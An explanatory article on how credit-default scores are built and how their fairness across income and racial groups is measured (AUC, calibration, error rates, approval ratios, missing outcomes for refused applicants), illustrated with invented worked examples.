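# Fairness of credit-default and risk-scoring models across income and demographic groups: how performance gaps are measured

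## How does a credit score become a lending decision?

A credit score is a number that ranks people by their predicted chance of repaying a debt, with higher scores for safer borrowers. Banks, card issuers and mortgage companies use scores to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. Because the predictions are wrong for some people, lenders turn away some applicants who would have repaid and lend to others who stop paying. Researchers who study the fairness of these models examine whether such mistakes affect some groups more often, and have looked mostly at racial minorities and people with low incomes. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, where three private companies hold records on nearly every adult.

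Ana, an invented mortgage applicant, is a 30-year-old dental hygienist who earns $4,800 a month before tax and rents in a poor part of her city. She has two credit cards and a car loan, and she opened the oldest of these accounts four years ago. She once left a phone bill unpaid, and the phone company sent it to a debt collector.

### What the file holds

When Ana applies, the lender orders her credit file from one or more of the three national credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion). Tens of thousands of firms voluntarily send the bureaus monthly updates (Gibbs, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024, *Consumer Credit Reporting Data*). For each account, the file gives the type, opening date, limit or loan amount, balance and payment record. It also lists bankruptcies, debts in collection and recent requests by lenders to see the file.

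According to Gibbs and colleagues, credit records leave out most buy-now-pay-later loans, pawnshop and car-title loans, and anything borrowed from family. Most unpaid rent and utility bills are also left out, but a bill that reaches a collector can appear, as Ana's did. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked the credit records of over 25 million Americans to census and tax data and found that collections on phone, television, electricity and gas bills were the most common serious delinquency among young adults.

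A thin file is one with few accounts or a short history. Ana's file is fairly thin, and with much less in it she would have no score. FICO (2026), the company behind the most widely used US scores, requires at least one account that has been open for six months and at least one that a lender has reported on in the past six months. Its main rival, VantageScore 4.0, has neither requirement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025), a federal regulator, estimates that in December 2020 about 2.7% of US adults had no credit record, 9.8% had a record without a score, and 87.5% had a score. The bureau's older, much-quoted estimate that 11% had no record in 2010 has been corrected to 5.8%.

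Bakker and colleagues matched credit files to census records person by person and found a larger share of people without a file, 9% at age 30. But that share hardly varies with parental income. So most poorer Americans have files, and the differences that matter are in what the files contain.

### From file to probability

Credit scores usually predict default, which means falling 90 or more days behind on any account in the borrower's credit file within a set period, normally the next two years. Using such a score to decide on Ana's mortgage assumes that people who fall behind on one debt are a worse risk on the next, because the score doesn't predict whether she will repay that particular loan. Gibbs and colleagues point out that a borrower who loses a job in a recession is treated the same as one who simply chose not to pay.

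Default rates depend heavily on how a study defines default, what period it covers and whom it includes, so these need checking before rates are compared across studies. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) found in *Credit Scores* that 18.4% of a representative US sample had a debt at least 90 days late in the following eight quarters. They leave out collections, so Ana's phone bill would not count, but they include people who were already at least 90 days late. Bakker and colleagues count collections and look back over four years. They found that 62% of 30-year-olds from the poorest fifth of families had a serious delinquency, against 20% of those from the richest fifth. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) drop everyone already in default before fitting a model, and describe this as standard practice among credit-risk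 modellers.

FICO and VantageScore both come from logistic regression. The method gives each fact in the file a weight, adds up the weighted facts, and treats the total as the natural logarithm of the odds of repaying. A toy version with three inputs could be:

ln(odds of repaying) = 3.2 − 1.0 × (any debt in collection) − 2.0 × (share of card limits in use) + 0.1 × (years since first account)

Ana has a debt in collection, uses 60% of her card limits and opened her first account four years ago. Her total is 3.2 − 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.4. That makes her odds of repaying e^1.4, or about 4 to 1, and her predicted chance of default about 20%.

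The modeller estimates the weights from old files whose outcomes are already known. Let y be 1 for a past borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted, and let p be the model's predicted chance of repayment. The fitting procedure gives each borrower a penalty of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)] and searches for the weights with the smallest total penalty. If the model predicts an 80% chance of repayment, the penalty is 0.22 if the borrower repays and 1.61 if she defaults, so confident mistakes add heavily to the total. Waiting for outcomes also delays testing. Meursault and colleagues trained their first model on files from 2000 and 2001 and could test it only on files from 2004 onwards, because they had to wait two more years to learn who had defaulted.

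Real models use many more inputs. FICO says payment history accounts for roughly 35% of its score, amounts owed for 30%, length of credit history for 15%, and credit mix and new credit for 10% each.

Scoring companies turn a predicted probability into a score by rescaling its log odds, usually to a range of 300 to 850. The exact formulas are trade secrets, but suppose that a score of 600 means 4 to 1 odds of repayment and that every 40 points doubles the odds. Ana then scores 601. On this scale, the same drop in score adds much more risk for some borrowers than for others. A fall from 800 to 700 raises the chance of default from 0.8% to 4.2%, while a fall from 600 to 500 raises it from 20% to 59%.

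Gradient-boosted trees, which several of the fairness studies build with XGBoost software, estimate a probability differently. A decision tree splits borrowers into groups step by step, such as by whether they have a mortgage and then by how many cards they hold, and gives each group its own probability. A single tree is crude, so boosting builds many in sequence, fits each new tree to the cases the earlier ones predicted badly, and adds up their contributions.

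Tree models can weigh variables in combination. In Ana's toy formula, using 60% of her limits counts against her by 1.2, whatever else is in her file. A tree model can count the same usage more heavily against a borrower with a four-year-old file than one with a twenty-year-old file, if past borrowers' repayment showed that pattern. But nobody can read the reasons for its score off a list of weights. Blattner and Nelson's *How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of US mortgage applicants, used 219 credit-file variables in its tree models and 35 hand-picked ones in its logistic regression.

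### Income and the cut-off

None of those steps used Ana's salary or her race. *What's not in my FICO® Scores*, on FICO's consumer site, lists race, sex, marital status, age, salary, occupation, address and receipt of public assistance among the things the scores don't use. Race is excluded because of the law. Explanations for excluding income differ, though they could easily both be true. Gibbs and colleagues give the practical reason that the bureaus have never collected verified incomes as part of their standard data. Blattner and Nelson stress regulation. Because income correlates with race and other protected traits, a score that used it could be challenged under the doctrine of disparate impact, which can make a neutral rule unlawful if it harms a protected group without sufficient justification.

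Lenders usually consider income in a separate check of ability to pay. Ana's existing debts cost her $400 a month and the mortgage would cost $1,300, so her debt-to-income ratio would be 1,700 / 4,800, or about 35%. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys home loans from lenders, keeps this check separate from its score rules. In its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), it removed a minimum score but reminded lenders that they must still count a borrower's debts in the ratio and comply with the federal Ability to Repay rule. An applicant can therefore pass on score but be refused on income, and a study of scores alone will miss that refusal.

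Each lender sets a cut-off score and refuses applicants who fall below it. Meursault and colleagues model this choice by counting a repaid loan as a gain of 1 and a default as a loss of λ, which they set at 4 for a generic loan. A loan is then profitable on average only when the odds of repayment are better than λ to 1. For λ = 4 the cut-off on Ana's scale is 600, which she clears by one point. They estimate that a typical prime credit card lender may need as many as six good accounts to make up for one it writes off, and a subprime lender nearer three. Those ratios give cut-offs of 623 and 583, so the prime lender would refuse Ana and the subprime lender would accept her.

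Actual cut-offs are often round numbers. Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system used to require a score of at least 620 from a single borrower, which would have ruled Ana out. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) replaced that rule, for applications created from 16 November 2025, with a minimum standard on the company's own risk assessment, which combines the credit report with other facts from the loan application. A borrower's score also depends on the scoring model. Under Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*, lenders may now choose between an older FICO model and VantageScore 4.0 for the same loan.

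### Four ways a decision can turn out

A yes-or-no decision about someone who will or won't repay has four possible outcomes. Meursault and colleagues illustrate them with 100 imaginary people, scored from 0 to 100, and a cut-off of 60:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| Refused | 20 (false negatives) | 30 (true negatives) |

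"Positive" means repaying. A true positive is a repayer the model approves, and a false positive is a defaulter it approves. The true positive rate is the share of repayers the model approves, 40 out of 60. The false positive rate is the share of defaulters it approves, 10 out of 40. Most fairness measures in lending are based on these two rates or on the approval rate, which is 50 out of 100 here.

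Readers need to check which outcome a paper counts as positive, because much of the credit literature uses default. In a single paper, Blattner and Nelson count default as the positive when they check one measure of default against another, and repayment as the positive when they plot how well scores perform.

With λ = 4, the lender in the example breaks even, although four in five of its borrowers repay. If it lowers the cut-off to 40, it approves 70 people instead of 50, and the extra 20 include both repayers and defaulters. Because scores never separate the two groups perfectly, lowering the cut-off rejects fewer people who would repay but approves more who will default, and raising it does the reverse.

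### Who counts as low-income

Ana's lender has her payslips. Researchers who work from credit files have no such thing, and they have settled on at least three substitutes.

Meursault and colleagues classify people by where they live, comparing those inside and outside low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas. These are census tracts whose median income is under 80% of the median for the surrounding metropolitan area, or for the state if the tract is outside a metropolitan area. Blattner and Nelson use the credit bureau's income estimate, which comes from an algorithm developed on tax filings from 2008 to 2012. They call an applicant low-income if the estimate falls in the bottom quarter of their sample that year. Bakker and colleagues rank people by their parents' average household income when the child was 13 to 17, taken from tax records, rather than by their current income.

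These measures of low income identify different people. A woman who grew up poor and lives in a low- and moderate-income (LMI) area is low-income by address and parental income, but may well not be by her own earnings. A surgeon's daughter who earns little as an illustrator and lives in a rich suburb is low-income only by estimated current income. An LMI area also contains many households that are not poor, since half of its households earn more than the tract's median. Parental income never changes after childhood, whereas an estimate of current income can change every year.

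Results for one measure of income may not hold for another. Bakker and colleagues calculate that people's own income and wealth account for at most 10–35% of the repayment gaps between groups, including those between children of rich and poor parents. Current income therefore doesn't explain most of the gap by parental income. Similarly, a finding about low- and moderate-income areas may not apply to poor people who live elsewhere.

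US credit law does not treat income as a protected trait. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating on nine grounds, including race, sex, marital status, age and receipt of public assistance. A lender may therefore refuse an applicant because she earns too little, but not because some of her income comes from public assistance.

### Gaps in scores, in prediction and in approvals

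Credit scores can be unequal in several ways, including a gap in average scores. In 2020, the average VantageScore 4.0 was 630 for people whose parents were in the bottom fifth of incomes and 740 for those with parents in the top fifth, according to Bakker and colleagues. This gap alone does not show that the model makes more mistakes about people from low-income families, because they also default more often.

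A performance gap is a difference between groups in how well the model predicts, or in how often it errs. Blattner and Nelson found that a standard measure of how well scores rank people by risk was 9% lower for the lowest-income quarter of mortgage applicants than for the rest. An approval gap is a difference in the share of applicants who get the loan. It depends on the cut-off, the income check and who chose to apply, as well as the scores.

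Groups can differ in average scores, approval rates or lending errors without differing in the other two. For example, two groups of 100 applicants might have the same distribution of scores and each include 80 people who would repay and 20 who would default. In the first group, every repayer outscores every defaulter. In the second, scores are unrelated to repayment. If a lender approves the top 80 in each group, the groups have the same average score and approval rate. But in the first group the lender approves all 80 repayers and no defaulters, while in the second it can expect to approve 16 defaulters and reject 16 people who would have repaid.

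## Which measures compare a model's performance across groups?

Researchers use about ten measures to compare a lending model's performance across groups, and the same model can appear equal on some and unequal on others. A reader can calculate all of them by hand from an invented example with round numbers.

A lender scores 1,000 higher-income and 1,000 lower-income applicants. Each score is the predicted chance of repaying, in percent, and is either 95, 80 or 50. In both groups, the predicted chances match the actual repayment rates, so 80% of the people who score 80 repay. The groups differ only in how many people get each score.

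| Score | Higher-income: people | repay / default | Lower-income: people | repay / default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 700 | 665 / 35 | 300 | 285 / 15 |
| 80 | 200 | 160 / 40 | 300 | 240 / 60 |
| 50 | 100 | 50 / 50 | 400 | 200 / 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 875 / 125 | 1,000 | 725 / 275 |

The lender approves the top two bands and refuses the bottom one. If four repaid loans cover the loss from one default, it makes money on the top band, breaks even on the middle one and would lose money on the bottom one.

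| Measure | What it compares | Higher-income | Lower-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | how well scores rank repayers above defaulters | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| Gini | the same, on another scale | 0.535 | 0.519 |
| KS | the best separation at any one cut-off | 0.480 | 0.451 |
| Calibration error | predicted against actual repayment at each score | 0 | 0 |
| Balance, repayers | average score of people who repay | 89.7 | 77.6 |
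| Balance, defaulters | average score of people who default | 72.2 | 59.0 |
| True positive rate | share of repayers approved | 94.3% | 72.4% |
| False positive rate | share of defaulters approved | 60.0% | 27.3% |
| Repayment among the approved | share of approved people who repay | 91.7% | 87.5% |
| Approval rate | share of everyone approved | 90% | 60% |
| Average score | scores of everyone | 87.5 | 72.5 |

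In the formulas below, Y is again 1 for someone who repays and 0 for someone who defaults, D is 1 for someone the lender approves, S is the score, and G is the group. P(A | B) is the share of people with property B who also have property A.

### Ranking: AUC, Gini and KS

Pick one repayer and one defaulter at random from the same group. AUC is the chance that the repayer has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

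AUC = P(repayer scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

The higher-income group has 875 × 125 = 109,375 pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The repayer scores higher in 67,850 of them, and 32,175 are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is (67,850 + 16,087.5) / 109,375 = 0.767. The same calculation gives 0.760 for the lower-income group.

AUC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. For the higher-income group, a lender that approves only the top band has a false positive rate of 28% and a true positive rate of 76%. A lender that approves the top two bands has rates of 60% and 94.3%. The area under this group's curve is again 0.767.

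Scorecard builders tend to quote two relatives of AUC. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring* (2020) lists the Gini coefficient and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic as the most popular. Tasche (2006), in *Validation of internal rating systems and PD estimates*, explains the Gini coefficient, which bankers also call the accuracy ratio, as a difference between two probabilities:

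Gini = P(repayer scores higher) − P(defaulter scores higher) = 2 × AUC − 1

The conversion changes the size of a gap reported as a percentage. In the example, the lower-income group's AUC is 1% below the higher-income group's, but its Gini is 3% below for the same model.

*Credit Scores* reports that a conventional US credit score has had a Gini of around 0.7 (an AUC of about 0.85) since 2006, while the study's machine-learning model reaches 0.80 to 0.84 (an AUC of 0.90 to 0.92). Both models would probably score lower on new applicants, because the sample includes people already 90 days late, whose next default is easy to predict.

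The KS statistic is the largest gap between the two rates at any cut-off:

KS = largest value of (true positive rate − false positive rate)

*SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) gives 0.3 to 0.7 as the range of KS values that credit modellers usually accept. The example shows a weakness of using KS to compare groups. In the higher-income group, the largest gap is 48.0 points and occurs when the lender approves only the top band. In the lower-income group, it is 45.1 points and occurs when the lender approves the top two bands. Comparing 0.480 with 0.451 therefore compares two different lending policies, and the lender follows only one of them.

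AUC, Gini and KS compare people only with others in their own group, but a lender ranks all applicants together. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) proposes xAUC, which measures how often a repayer from one group outranks a defaulter from the other. In the example, a higher-income repayer outranks a lower-income defaulter 91% of the time (again counting ties as half), but a lower-income repayer outranks a higher-income defaulter only 58% of the time. The two groups' AUCs are nearly equal, so they don't reveal this gap.

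### Calibration and balance

A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score repay at the same rate whatever their group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) is the same for every group a, at every score s

This version works for any score, including one that runs from 300 to 850. When the score is a probability, researchers often also require that, in each group, 80% of the people who score 80 repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call this stricter version calibration within groups. The example satisfies it exactly.

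Real scores never do, so auditors need a number for how far off they are. The usual one is the expected calibration error, which *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, computes separately for each group:

ECE = sum over score bands of (share of the group in the band) × |actual repayment rate − average predicted rate|

If only 70% of lower-income people in the middle band repaid, instead of the predicted 80%, the group's average error would be 0.3 × 10 = 3 percentage points, because that band holds 30% of the group. A small average can hide a large error in one band, and in lending, errors in the band next to the cut-off affect who gets a loan. *KAISEN* therefore also reports the largest single error. It computes the average both with bands of equal width and with bands of equal headcount, because the choice of bands can change the result.

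Calibration is often easy to achieve. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of fairness definitions, notes that a flexible model with enough good data will come close to it even if no one tries to make the model fair. But calibrated scores can still be used to discriminate. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) imagine a bank that scores people only by zip code, ignoring their individual records, in a city where Black applicants live in areas with high default rates. If Black and white residents of each zip code default at similar rates, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank can use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants.

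The three-band lender could similarly ignore what it knows about individual lower-income applicants and give all 1,000 of them their group's average score, 72.5. The score would still be perfectly calibrated, because 72.5% of them repay. But nobody in the group would reach the cut-off of 80, so the lender would refuse all 725 people who would have repaid, up from 200. AUC would reveal this, since it falls to 0.5 when everyone has the same score.

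Balance works in the opposite direction. Calibration starts from people with the same score and looks at what they did, whereas balance starts from people who did the same thing and looks at their scores. Kleinberg and colleagues define it once for each outcome:

average of S among people with Y = 1 is the same in every group (balance for the positive class)

average of S among people with Y = 0 is the same in every group (balance for the negative class)

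The scores in this example are far from balanced. Among people who go on to repay, the average score is 77.6 for lower-income people and 89.7 for higher-income people, so the lower-income group looked about 12 points riskier despite having the same outcome. Defaulters show a similar gap, 59.0 against 72.2. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can be both calibrated and balanced only if the groups repay at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. No refinement short of perfect prediction would therefore remove these gaps while keeping the scores calibrated.

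### Errors at the cut-off

None of the measures so far involves an actual decision, except that KS searches for one. Once the lender sets a cut-off, each group has its own true and false positive rates, which in symbols are:

true positive rate = P(D = 1 | Y = 1)

false positive rate = P(D = 1 | Y = 0)

The lender approves 825 of the 875 higher-income repayers (94.3%) and 525 of the 725 lower-income repayers (72.4%). A lower-income person who would repay is more than four times as likely to be turned away (27.6% against 5.7%). Real gaps can be much smaller. Meursault and colleagues found a true positive rate of 91% outside low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas and 85% inside them, using a single cut-off set to maximise simulated profit.

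Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, turned these rates into two fairness criteria that most later work uses. Equal opportunity means that the true positive rate is the same in every group. Equalized odds means that the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both the same. A common way to reduce equalized odds to one number, which *KAISEN* uses, is to take whichever gap is larger:

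equalized-odds gap = larger of |gap in true positive rates| and |gap in false positive rates|

In the example the gaps are 21.9 and 32.7 points, so the answer is 32.7. That gap is among defaulters, of whom the lender approves 60% in the higher-income group and 27.3% in the lower-income group. The lender makes 75 bad loans in each group, but the rates differ because 275 people in the lower-income group would default, compared with 125 in the higher-income group.

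Those higher-income defaulters may not have benefited from their loans, since a default damages the borrower's credit record as well as costing the lender money. This question does not arise with equal opportunity, which leaves defaulters out.

Error rates are unreliable when they are based on few people. *KAISEN* warns that the sample behind a true positive rate is only the positive cases in the smaller group, however many people the study covers. In lending, most people repay, so the false positive rate is less reliable because it is calculated from the few who default. With 125 higher-income defaulters, the 60% figure has a margin of error of nearly 9 points either way, against 1.5 points for the true positive rate. The standard error on the difference between the example's two AUCs is almost 0.03, so a gap of 0.008 is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

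Repayment among the approved turns the conditioning round:

repayment rate among the approved = P(Y = 1 | D = 1)

The positive predictive value, here the share of approved borrowers who repay, is 825/900 = 91.7% for higher-income borrowers and 525/600 = 87.5% for lower-income ones. The cut-off was the same for everyone, but most higher-income borrowers came from the top band, while lower-income borrowers were split evenly between the top and middle bands. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that a lower rate in one group can mean either a more lenient standard or a riskier group. Comparing borrowers just above the cut-off helps distinguish the two. In this example they are the middle band, and 80% of them repay in both groups.

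Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, define predictive parity as equal repayment rates across groups among the approved and also among the refused. In this example, the refused repay at 50% in both groups only because the lender refused a single band. Benger and Ligett stress that one cut-off generally breaks predictive parity even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. For equalized odds, by contrast, Hardt and colleagues show that if repayers have the same distribution of scores in every group, and defaulters do too, any single cut-off produces equal error rates.

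Researchers disagree about whether unequal error rates should count against a credit model. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) concludes that equal error rates are the best criterion for lending, partly because a calibrated model can still have large gaps in error rates between groups. Part of its argument is that no lending outcome is always better for the customer, whereas every college applicant would rather be admitted. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) rejects the criterion for risk scores because a model can be perfectly calibrated, with the same AUC in every group, and still have unequal error rates, a case very close to the three-band example.

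Some of this disagreement arises because some measures evaluate the score and others evaluate the lending decisions based on it. Even when a score is as good as possible for both groups, a single cut-off can produce different error rates. Reducing that difference then requires changing the cut-offs or gathering better information, since re-estimating the same model won't help.

Unequal error rates are poor evidence that a model is worse at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people in one group. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined predictions of violent rearrest in Broward County, Florida. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet among defendants who were not rearrested, the model would wrongly flag a far larger share of Black defendants than white defendants. They then deliberately made the predictions for Black defendants less accurate by grouping high-risk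 and low-risk people together. The false positive rates became equal only once the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Approval rates and average scores

The approval-rate ratio takes no account of repayment:

approval-rate ratio = P(D = 1 | lower-income) / P(D = 1 | higher-income)

In the example, the ratio is 60% / 90% = 0.67. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US guidelines on hiring, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, so this lender would fail, though what the ratio means legally for a lender is a separate matter. Some papers call this the disparate-impact ratio. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) applies it under that name to survey data from four East African countries, but the model used on that data predicts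 who has a bank account, not who defaults.

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to requiring equal approval rates. A lender could meet the requirement by choosing carefully in one group and approving people at random in the other. The requirement would also rule out a perfect model when the groups repay at different rates. In the example, a lender who could foresee every outcome would approve 875 higher-income people and 725 lower-income people. The approval rates would be unequal, though their ratio of 0.83 narrowly passes the four-fifths rule. So about half of the gap between the model's ratio of 0.67 and a ratio of 1 reflects different repayment rates, and the rest comes from the model's inability to tell people apart within a band.

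The ratio also depends on whether the analyst counts approvals or refusals. If a lender refuses 40% of lower-income applicants and 10% of higher-income ones, the ratio of refusal rates is 4 and the ratio of approval rates is about 0.67. When nearly everyone is approved, the two ratios can give opposite impressions. Approval rates of 95% and 99% have a ratio of 0.96, which suggests little disparity, but the first group is refused five times as often.

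The standardized mean difference compares scores before any cut-off exists:

standardized mean difference = (average score of group − average score of reference group) / standard deviation of scores

The average score is 72.5 for the lower-income group and 87.5 for the higher-income group, a gap of −15 points. Dividing the gap by a standard deviation lets an analyst compare it across scoring systems with different ranges, such as a score from 300 to 850 and a probability from 0 to 100. Analysts disagree about which standard deviation to use. Averaging the two groups' variances and taking the square root gives 16.8 points and a standardized difference of −0.89, while the standard deviation of all 2,000 scores is 18.4 points and gives −0.82.

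These two measures are popular because a lender can compute them from its own applications on the day it makes its decisions. Measuring repayment among approved applicants requires waiting a year or two. All the other measures in the table, from AUC to the false positive rate, also require knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. The example includes this information, but real lenders never see it.

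### Where AUC misleads

AUC is the most common headline number in this field, and it has two traps.

AUC depends on how widely risk varies within a group, as well as on how good the model is. For example, suppose two more groups of 1,000 people are scored with the same three bands and the same correct predictions, and 72.5% of each group repay, as in the lower-income group. If one group has 500 people in the top band and 500 in the bottom band, its AUC is 0.78. If the other has 750 in the middle band and 250 in the bottom band, its AUC is 0.64.

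A model can be equally well calibrated for two groups and use all the data it has about each person, yet have a higher AUC for one group because people in that group differ more in their risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the general point that the distribution of true risk in a group determines its AUC, so a model's designer can do little to change it with the same data.

A lower AUC for low-income borrowers has at least two possible explanations. Their real chances of repaying may be similar, or their credit files may contain too little information to tell them apart, so that even a good model predicts something close to the group average for everyone. Both can produce the same AUC, so a more informative test is whether richer data or a better model raises the group's AUC. Corbett-Davies and Goel still regard AUC as a reasonable, if imperfect, overall measure of prediction because it adjusts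 for differences in how often groups default. That seems fair, as long as readers don't treat a gap in AUC as proof that the model was badly built.

The other problem with AUC is that it covers every cut-off, including ones no lender would use. *One Curve, Different Weights* (Baranovski, 2026) gives an example with ten applicants, five of whom will repay. Model A has an AUC of 0.80 and model B has 0.72, but the lender has money for only three loans. Model A's top three are two repayers and a defaulter, while model B's top three all repay. Model A has the higher AUC because it ranks the other seven applicants better, though none of them would get a loan.

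The same thing happens between groups, and Baranovski's formula shows how much each cut-off counts. AUC equals ½ plus a weighted average of the gap between the true and false positive rates at each cut-off, with weights that depend on where the group's scores lie. For the three-band example:

higher-income: 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.480 + 0.15 × 0.343 = 0.767

lower-income: 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.339 + 0.35 × 0.451 = 0.760

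In each line, the middle term is for a lender that approves only the top band, and the last term is for the lender's actual policy of approving the top two. Approving everyone or no one does not separate borrowers, so it adds nothing. The actual policy has a weight of 0.15 in one group and 0.35 in the other. The two AUCs are almost identical, but they average over different mixtures of lending policies, with most of the weight on policies this lender does not follow.

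Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUC, when read as an average over a lender's possible costs, weights those costs differently for each model. A lender's costs determine which risks are worth taking, and they do not depend on which model it uses. Hand therefore proposed replacing AUC with the H-measure, which fixes the weights in advance. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that AUC is consistent if the cut-off is drawn at random from the applicants' scores instead of being set at the best point for the lender's costs. Their mathematics is sound, but lenders choose cut-offs for profit, so Hand's reading is closer to how credit scores are used in practice.

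Baranovski suggests comparing groups using the same set of weights for both, ideally weights that reflect the lender's own policy. With a single cut-off, this means comparing each group's true positive rate minus its false positive rate at that cut-off. In the example, the difference is 0.343 for higher-income applicants and 0.451 for lower-income applicants, so the lower-income group scores much higher despite its slightly worse AUC. Its score is higher because the lender rejects most of the lower-income defaulters, but the lender also rejects more than a quarter of the lower-income repayers.

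## How are gaps measured when outcomes and group membership are missing?

Nobody knows whether the applicants a lender refused would have repaid, and US lenders outside the mortgage market usually don't know their applicants' race. Researchers have to fill in the missing facts with assumptions, and a wrong assumption can hide, exaggerate or reverse a gap.

### Refused applicants

Statisticians call the missing outcomes a selective labels problem because the lender's own decisions determine which outcomes (labels) anyone sees. For example, *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 2012 records from the online lender LendingClub, which include 53,367 loans and 337,277 refusals, so outcomes exist for only 14% of applications.

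Suppose the lender in the three-band example, which refused 500 of its 2,000 applicants, tests its model on approved borrowers only:

| | Higher-income | Lower-income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, all applicants | 94.3% | 72.4% | 21.9 points |
| True positive rate, approved only | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| True positive rate if only the top band passed, all applicants | 76.0% | 39.3% | 36.7 points |
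| The same, approved only | 80.6% | 54.3% | 26.3 points |
| AUC, all applicants | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.008 |
| AUC, approved only | 0.670 | 0.671 | −0.002 |

The gap disappears at the current cut-off because the lender's records include only repayers it approved. If the lender uses the same records to test a stricter cut-off, it finds a gap that is 10 points too small. The AUCs fall by about 0.1 and their order reverses, because approved borrowers differ less in risk than applicants do. Approval rates are not affected by this problem, so *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) leaves them out of its analysis.

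Without any assumption about whether refused applicants would have repaid, the records are consistent with a wide range of gaps. If all 400 refused lower-income applicants would have repaid, that group's true positive rate is 525/925, or 57%. If none would have, it is 100%. The same calculation gives 89% to 100% for the higher-income group. The lower-income rate could therefore be anywhere from 43 points below the higher-income rate to 11 points above it.

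The simplest approach, which credit modellers call "known good-bad", is to exclude rejected applicants and treat approved borrowers as representative of all applicants. It works only if approved borrowers resemble all applicants, but lenders deliberately try to approve people who are more likely to repay.

Reject inference means estimating how refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists reweighing among the usual techniques. If a lender approved one in four applicants with a certain profile, reweighing counts each approved borrower with that profile four times. This assumes that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded traits would repay at the same rate. The assumption fails if a loan officer refused some of them for a good reason that was not recorded. Reweighing also cannot help with profiles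 that the lender always refuses, such as the bottom band in the example, because they have no approved borrowers to count.

More complex statistics may not fix the method. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 credit applications, and 169 of the accepted borrowers defaulted. In 2013, researchers tried to correct for the bank's rejection of the applicants it considered riskiest. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026), by one of those researchers, reruns the analysis and finds that the data are not enough to determine the correction.

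Researchers with credit files can also check whether refused applicants repaid their other debts. Blattner and Nelson do this for mortgages, counting a refused applicant as a defaulter if they fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line in the next two years. This assumes that behaviour on those debts predicts mortgage repayment equally well in every group. The assumption holds only roughly, since among approved borrowers who defaulted on their mortgage, 46% of low-income borrowers had also defaulted on another debt, compared with 31% of higher-income ones.

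An appendix to their study uses refused applicants' repayment of other debts to estimate how often they would have repaid a mortgage. Among approved minority borrowers who score above 620, 93% of those who kept up with their other debts also kept up with the mortgage, compared with 72% of those who defaulted on them. About 32% of refused minority applicants defaulted on other debts, so their expected mortgage repayment rate is 0.68 × 93% + 0.32 × 72%, or 86%. The same calculation gives 93% for refused non-minority applicants. It assumes that refused applicants would have repaid a mortgage as often as approved borrowers with the same record on other debts. That may be false, since lenders may have refused some applicants because the monthly payments would have taken too much of their income.

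The appendix also reports a 14-point gap in true positive rates between minority and other applicants at a score of 620, with default measured on other debts for all applicants, and a 5-point gap among approved borrowers, with default measured on mortgages. The two figures are only loosely comparable, though the difference between them resembles the distortion in the table above. The definition of default changes along with the sample, and the formula for the approved group gives the share of people above the cut-off who repay, which is not a true positive rate.

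Lenders sometimes approve more loans for reasons unrelated to the applicants, and the extra loans show how often some people they normally refuse would default. Blattner and Nelson use examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law that encourages banks to lend throughout their communities, because banks approve more loans just before an exam. Suppose a bank normally approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, of whom 30 default, and before an exam approves 650 of 1,000 similar applicants, of whom 38 default. The 50 extra borrowers account for 8 extra defaults, a rate of 16%, compared with 5% for the usual borrowers. Researchers can repeat this calculation for each group.

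The calculation requires that exam dates don't attract a different kind of applicant, and that the bank adds borrowers without dropping any it would usually accept. Even then, it covers only people near the cut-off. To cover applicants whom even a generous bank refuses, Blattner and Nelson assume that true risk and the errors in scores both follow bell curves. This remedy relies less than the others here on refused people resembling approved ones, but it needs far more data than most lenders have.

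### Unrecorded race

US mortgage lenders must record applicants' race, but for most other loans, rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally forbid lenders to ask about it. Regulators and researchers have therefore inferred race from names and addresses, usually with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB's *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014) explains the version the bureau adopted for its fair-lending work.

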